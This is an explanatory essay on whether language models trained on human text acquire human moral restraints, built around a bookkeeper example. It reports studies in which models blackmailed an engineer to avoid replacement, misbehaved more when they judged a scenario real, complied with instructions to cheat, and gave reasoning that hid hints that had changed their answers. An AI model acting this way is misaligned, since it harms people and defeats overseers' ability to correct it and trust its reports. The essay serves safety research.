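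Borchers and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which is no longer among the strongest models, with simple instructions and a single set of chemistry lessons. They suggest that training on authentic think-aloud data could help. They didn't study moral decisions, but if the same tendency extends to them, a model asked to fill in the bookkeeper's thoughts would produce a tidy argument for returning the money. It would leave out the plan she half formed and dropped, which the log also omits.

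### Whether a model acts on the reasons it gives

Suppose a clone trained on all this text keeps the company's books and writes a few sentences of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before each decision. It writes "This is a tenant's deposit, so I should investigate", and then investigates. The sentence may have led to the choice, or something else may have produced both.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, for instance if the clone has misread the name on the account.

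*Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness in which researchers planted a hint by attributing an answer to an authority figure or by giving a model examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. *Lie to Me* also cites a comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20 percent of the time.

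Suppose a manager remarks that the $180 is "probably ours", and such remarks change 40 of the clone's decisions. At that rate, the clone would mention the remark in its reasoning for fewer than 8 of them. For the rest, it would give an argument about deposits and dates. To anyone who has only the written reasoning, the remark is a hidden cause of the clone's action, just as the phone call was a hidden cause of the bookkeeper's.

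Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes replacing step $s_k$ of the reasoning with a contradictory step $s'_k$, written $do(s_k = s'_k)$ in the notation of causal models, and having the model produce the later steps and the answer again. In the bookkeeper example, the researcher could change "a tenant's deposit" to "the company's own money" and see whether the clone now writes it off. If such changes rarely alter the clone's decisions, the written reasoning is weak evidence of how it decides.

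The result of such a test depends on its design. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo, an edit that changes the wording but not the meaning, and scores every case, including those the model originally got wrong. Suppose the clone originally decides 60 of 100 cases correctly, and follows the edited reasoning in 50 of those 60 but in only 10 of the other 40. Testing only the correct decisions would give a rate of 83 percent for how often the reasoning governs the decision, but the rate across all cases is 60 percent.

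The clone's reasoning must also be consistent with its decision, so a change in the answer alone isn't enough. *RFEval* (2026) therefore sets two requirements. The output must keep the same position from the reasoning through to the answer, both with and without the inserted reasoning, and the insertion must change the position taken in the reasoning or the answer.

Passing both kinds of edit test would show that the written reasoning can influence the decision, but not that it includes every other influence. The manager's remark, for example, could still have determined what the clone wrote. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) argues that outward behavior can be misleading about faithfulness, and intervenes on the model's internal layers to test whether its answers pass through representations connected with the written reasoning.

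Training can strengthen the connection. *Measuring AI Reasoning* describes methods that penalize a model when changes to its reasoning leave its answer unaffected, or that train it so that important steps really do influence the answer, with gains on standard mathematics problems. (Safety training that works on the stated reasons themselves is a separate matter.)

The bookkeepers' false reports would have a different effect if the clone's stated reasons were more strongly connected to its actions. Of the 100 bookkeepers, 80 say they acted from conscience, but only 60 did. Suppose a clone gives reasons in the same proportions and always acts on them. When the audits stop, it pads 20 invoices out of 100, while the bookkeepers pad 40. The clone behaves more honestly than the bookkeepers because it acts on the 20 false claims of conscience as if they were true. If its reasons don't govern its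 actions, it could copy all 80 claims and still pad 40 invoices.

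## Whether language models trained on human text have acquired the restraints

A language model's training text contains far more about restraint than any bookkeeper's log. The model has acquired human restraints in a weak sense if it holds back about as often as people do in situations like those in the text. It has acquired them in a stronger sense only if it also responds to what restrains people, so that it acts differently when a write-off starts to hurt someone or an audit becomes likely. A model can meet the first condition without the second. For example, the clone trained only on audited months never padded an invoice, but it would have behaved the same way whether or not the audits continued.

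### The argument that a good imitator shares human limits

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who had it would accept everyone's death. A program that took control and let humanity die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. But training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from humans, and an advanced one should come close. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts that such an imitator would cause extinction needs an unusually careful argument, and they reply to six arguments by other writers.

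The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a program must decide what to think about to predict well. The part that makes these decisions has accurate prediction as its goal, and it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need beliefs about the effects of its choices. Until a calculation ends, this part's choices have affected only that calculation. A model of the calculation alone explains everything the part has experienced and is much simpler than a model in which its choices also affect the outside world. The part would therefore have no reason to think it could take control of anything.

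Yudkowsky also notes that a program that can imitate a person making plans must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. If the imitator works out how a person would use emails to get computers manufactured, its planning part has produced a list of keystrokes, but nobody has shown that any part of the program would send the emails.

A third argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*, is that part of the network might have its own goals, imitate humans well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue those goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter object that nothing in the training data would teach this part that it is in a network that people will later deploy. They also argue that training would gradually remove it. The network must already contain something that computes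 what a human would do, and the scheming part only approves the result, so a constant "yes" would work as well. They admit that this second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

Paul Christiano argues that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that its data come from distant intelligent beings, who imitate humans faithfully until a deliberate error would serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis without these beings explains the same data.

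David Krueger's objection, which bears most directly on restraint, is that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule wherever it fits the recorded actions. In the bookkeeper's case, "balance the account as fast as possible" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for theft. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner must fit all its data, and that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure a result. Their reply is convincing for world domination, but for theft it works only if the data include enough cases of people resisting temptation. A log in which a temptation comes up once in 500 decisions may contain very few such cases, though a large library contains many.

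The last argument comes from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model concludes that it is a character in a tale about a superintelligent AI and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author whom the model imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the model's story might describe a takeover but wouldn't contain a plan that works. This protects against feats that no human can manage, but not against blackmail, because any competent novelist can write a threatening letter that would work on a real person.

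Cohen and Hutter discuss only extinction. People lie, steal and blackmail, so a good imitator would sometimes do so too. Nobody has taken over the world, but that is weak evidence of restraint, since nobody has had the means. Cohen and Hutter's claim that few people would accept extinction even with total control does rest on conscience. It is plausible, but no one has ever been in that position, so a learner would have to get this restraint from what people write.

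They also limit their conclusion to imitation. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents. Today's language models are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning can lead a model to often take actions that people rarely take.

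### Approval as the source of human restraint

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people seldom act like ruthless planners because of an innate reward in the brain that he calls *Approval Reward*. When the bookkeeper and a friend are talking and paying attention to each other, the bookkeeper feels good if the friend seems pleased and bad if the friend seems upset. The reward then spreads to times when the friend is absent and the bookkeeper only imagines what the friend would think. In Byrnes's view, this is why people follow social norms, and take pride in following them, even when nobody is watching.

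On this account, conscience grows out of concern for reputation. In the experiments, some people shared money even though nobody could know. That fits the account, but it fits a conscience independent of reputation equally well, since an imagined audience and a private principle would lead to the same gift. The brain circuit that Byrnes proposes is still a hypothesis.

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward differs from ordinary rewards because it responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, not to behavior that someone can see. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following them, and it would have no reason to follow them unobserved.

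Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain how people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car gives up small pleasures but feels proud right away, and perhaps tells friends about the progress. A plan whose first step would bring no approval lacks this immediate motive, so people rarely pursue such plans and distrust those who do.

According to Byrnes, language models act to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because imitation of humans has shaped them heavily. Pessimists say that this behavior is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't know who is right, and he does not expect language models to develop into artificial general intelligence anyway. He is more confident that agents built by reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do.

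The disagreement about language models is partly about whether conduct copied from people lasts without the reward that produced it in them. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward probably operates thousands of times a day in most people, which would keep renewing their restraint. A model that has finished pretraining has no such reward to renew the restraint it copied. Later training on a different reward could erode that restraint, or strengthen it if the people who score the model's answers prefer honest ones.

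### How human a safe motive has to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a safe system needs motives much like ours. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems will develop strange drives and that a powerful system with such drives would be catastrophic. In an essay responding to the book, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith accepts that strange drives are likely and that a system which shaped the whole future according to slightly wrong values would make that future nearly worthless. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and reject what he calls *rogue* options, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown.

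In Carlsmith's framework, whether a system goes rogue depends on four things: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden act itself, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power it could gain. The second resembles conscience, and the third fear of punishment. He relies mostly on the second, an aversion to the act regardless of its consequences.

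He uses two AI systems to illustrate how imprecise such an aversion can be. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", an alien concept that leads to honest behavior in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second system is still safe if the two concepts agree in the situations it meets. Human concepts of honesty also differ. Two people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about far-fetched examples and still both be trustworthy in an unusual situation.

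The bookkeeper's clone could have a "schmonest" restraint of this kind. Suppose one clone never writes off money that a tenant would lose, while another never writes off anything in an account whose name contains the word "deposit". The two may act identically on every case in the log. But if the company starts to hold some of the tenants' money under "prepaid rent", the second clone's restraint won't protect that money.

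Carlsmith thinks that rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognizing cats in photographs than like drawing the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd definition of a cat can still label nearly every photograph correctly, but a search for the image that best fits that definition is more likely to expose the oddity. Errors in the clone's restraint therefore matter less when the clone only has to reject bad write-offs than when a powerful search looks for profitable entries that the restraint happens to permit.

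He takes that second danger seriously. A system that pursues a distant goal and has an aversion to lying may find a harmful route that involves no lies, or decide that one lie is worth the gain. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down power, and he would want any period of such reliance to be short. His argument makes it less necessary for safety that models acquire restraints in the stronger sense, but someone still has to find out where a model's version of a restraint differs from ours.

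### The first answer that comes up

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested whether GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, shares the human tendency to think first of options that are both likely and good. For each of several dozen quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, they asked for the average $C_a$, the ideal $C_i$, and the first number that came to mind, $C_s$. They measured the lean toward the ideal as

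$$\alpha = (C_a - C_s) \times \operatorname{sign}(C_a - C_i),$$

which is positive if the first number falls on the ideal side of the average. In one run, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours of television as the average, 2 as the ideal and 2.5 as its first number, so $\alpha$ was 1.

The lean was positive for 24 of the 36 quantities analyzed ($p = 0.033$), some of which concern dishonesty. For the number of lies told in a week, the average was 8.46, the ideal was 0, and the first number was 3.5.

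But GPT-4 may have tended to answer with small numbers whatever the question. Its first numbers averaged between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 quantities, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Given the averages and ideals in the paper, a program that answered 3 to every question would have been on the ideal side 26 times, more often than GPT-4 was.

A second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem. The prompt described an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. In one version, more hours earned a better grade, and in another, fewer hours did. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both, but its first number shifted toward the better grades. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a later version of the work, reports similar shifts in areas such as public health and economic trends.

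If the tendency extends from numbers to plans, a model asked for ideas would suggest theft less often than its own estimate of how common theft is implies. Even then, imitation might not be the cause, because GPT-4 had also been post-trained. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models often can't produce answers in the proportions they correctly describe, and traces this to instruction tuning.

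### Dishonest instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and machines directly in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using the die-roll game from the research on conscience. Some participants reported ten rolls themselves, and others handed the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Share who chose full honesty |
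|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling a machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

About half of the participants in the third row chose demonstrations that included cheating, although almost everyone who reported in person was honest. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it morally easier to lie when they don't have to state the lie explicitly. What a clone learns therefore also depends on the restraints of whoever selects the training data, and those restraints may be weaker than usual.

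In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42 percent of the people complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. In a second game, participants reported income subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Fully dishonest instructions were followed by 26 percent of the people and 61 percent of the machine agents.

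The difference remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people and machines, so it doesn't come from the wording. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied with instructions to cheat in the die-roll game. A warning against dishonesty reduced cheating, and it worked best when it explicitly forbade false reports of the die roll and came right after the user's instructions.

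These models did not reproduce the human agents' refusals. A model that copied those agents faithfully would have cheated in the die-roll game about 42 percent of the time. Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to a moral cost that human agents bear and machines do not. But developers also train models to do what users ask, and that training alone could have overridden a tendency to refuse that the models had learned from text. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings, and the researchers suggest that developers may have optimized newer models more strongly to please users. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

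### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether models would turn against their employers. The models worked for fictional companies and had harmless business goals. Some then learned that a new version would replace them, or that the company was moving away from the goal it had given them. In one scenario, described by Fortune (2025), the model could either accept replacement or threaten to expose an engineer's affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. Models often did such things even when explicitly told not to.

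Some models described blackmail as wrong before they committed it. gentic.news quotes Grok's reasoning, which called blackmail "risky and unethical" but possibly the most effective approach. A model can evidently reproduce people's moral language without having acquired their restraints.

Dataconomy (2025) quotes the researchers' statement that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The programmer Simon Willison highlights another limitation from the report, that the prompts put many important pieces of information right next to each other. When a thriller mentions an affair on the same page as a threat to the hero, the writer intends the hero to use it. A model that had learned perfectly how such stories continue would write the blackmail, because a human author would. The blog post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, also cites a test that linked the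 models' self-preservation to a single line in the instructions about continuing to pursue their goals.

In a variation, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. According to gentic.news, the blackmail rate was 55.1 percent when Claude said the situation was real and 6.5 percent when it said it was a test.

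The percentages are consistent with Claude behaving better when it believes someone is checking, as people do, but they don't establish it. If Claude does behave this way, it may have learned the human response to an audience from its training text, or learned from later training that testers reward good behavior. However, the percentages describe what Claude wrote, which may not be what it believed, and the researchers didn't assign the statements. Suppose that Claude's reasoning turns dramatic in half of all runs, and that a dramatic run tends to include both "this is real" and a threat, while a sober run includes neither. The two rates could then differ widely even if the statement had no effect on the decision. The experiment measured $P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{"real"})$, but a causal interpretation requires $P(\text{blackmail} \mid do(\text{"real"}))$. Researchers could estimate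 the latter by writing the statement into Claude's reasoning themselves and letting the model continue.

### Telling imitation from later training

All the models in these experiments had been through post-training, so a lapse doesn't by itself show that imitation failed to pass on a restraint. The same is true of the simulations in Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, where agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts. Nor does good conduct by itself show that imitation passed on a restraint, since later training may have supplied it.

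Comparing the finished model with the *base model*, the same model after pretraining alone, would help separate the effects of imitation from those of later training. Suppose researchers give a base model 1,000 ledgers in which it could make an entry that quietly takes a tenant's money, and it does so in 10 of them. If human bookkeepers do so equally often in similar records, imitation has copied their rate. If the finished model then takes the money in 200 ledgers, later training weakened the restraint. If instead the base model takes the money in 200 ledgers and the finished model in none, later training supplied the restraint, and the finished model's honesty is no evidence of what imitation achieved.

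Comparing a model's behavior with people's is hard to do well, because a base model continues whatever text it receives. It may continue a ledger with honest entries and a crime novel with a theft, and both could be good imitation. Researchers would have to present the same temptation in several kinds of text and compare the model's continuations with what people do, or write, in each kind.

According to the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic considered two explanations for the blackmail by its own models. Either post-training had accidentally rewarded bad behavior, or the behavior came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to suppress it. Anthropic concluded, according to the blog, that the second explanation was correct. This would fit the comparison with a thriller, since the model would have copied human writing well, including the parts in which characters show no restraint.

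### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, describes attempts to remove the behavior. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the same evaluation. However, training on prompts very similar to the evaluation reduced blackmail significantly without improving the model's results in a separate automated assessment of its conduct. In a technical account of the work, Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

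Another experiment compared demonstrations of good conduct with the same demonstrations plus reasons. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short news summary, gives the results of a test in which the model had an opportunity to commit blackmail.

| Training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 22% |
| Good responses without ethical deliberation | 15% |
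| The same responses with ethical deliberation | 3% |

Training on good conduct alone lowered the rate by 7 percentage points, and training on good conduct with reasons lowered it by 19. The responses were otherwise the same, so something in the added deliberation made the difference. It could have been the reasons themselves or the habit of deliberating before acting. Training on equally long deliberation that gave poor reasons for the same good conduct would help to tell which.

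The company also trained a model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, where the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. These conversations differ considerably from the blackmail test because the user faces the temptation, not the model. Yet according to Clauday, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens that resembled the test. According to a copy of Anthropic's post on MarketNews, documents about Claude's *constitution*, the company's description of the character it wants Claude to have, cut misalignment by more than a factor of three when combined with stories about a well-behaved AI.

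The stories suggest that a reason can influence a model even if it was never anyone's real motive, since their characters are fictional and made no real decisions. The bookkeepers' false claims of conscience might also be useful training text.

Anthropic designed both the training and the tests. The blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, so a newer model might recognize it, and Claude had already behaved better when it said it was being tested. The separate assessment is therefore more informative than the perfect score, and Anthropic reports that behavior in that assessment has kept improving.

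Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separate reasons from conduct more cleanly. After pretraining, they train a model on synthetic documents that discuss its *Model Spec*, a description of how the developer wants it to behave, and then on demonstrations of good behavior. Two models trained on identical demonstrations can end up with different values if the earlier documents discussed different Model Specs. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

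This result is relevant to the bookkeeper's log, which fits several motives equally well. Suppose two models train on the same entries, in which she investigates every discrepancy involving a tenant's money. Before that, one model trained on documents explaining that bookkeepers investigate because a tenant could lose $180, and the other on documents explaining that auditors fine careless companies. Li and colleagues did not test this case, but their finding suggests that the two models could keep identical books for years and then behave differently in the first month without an audit.
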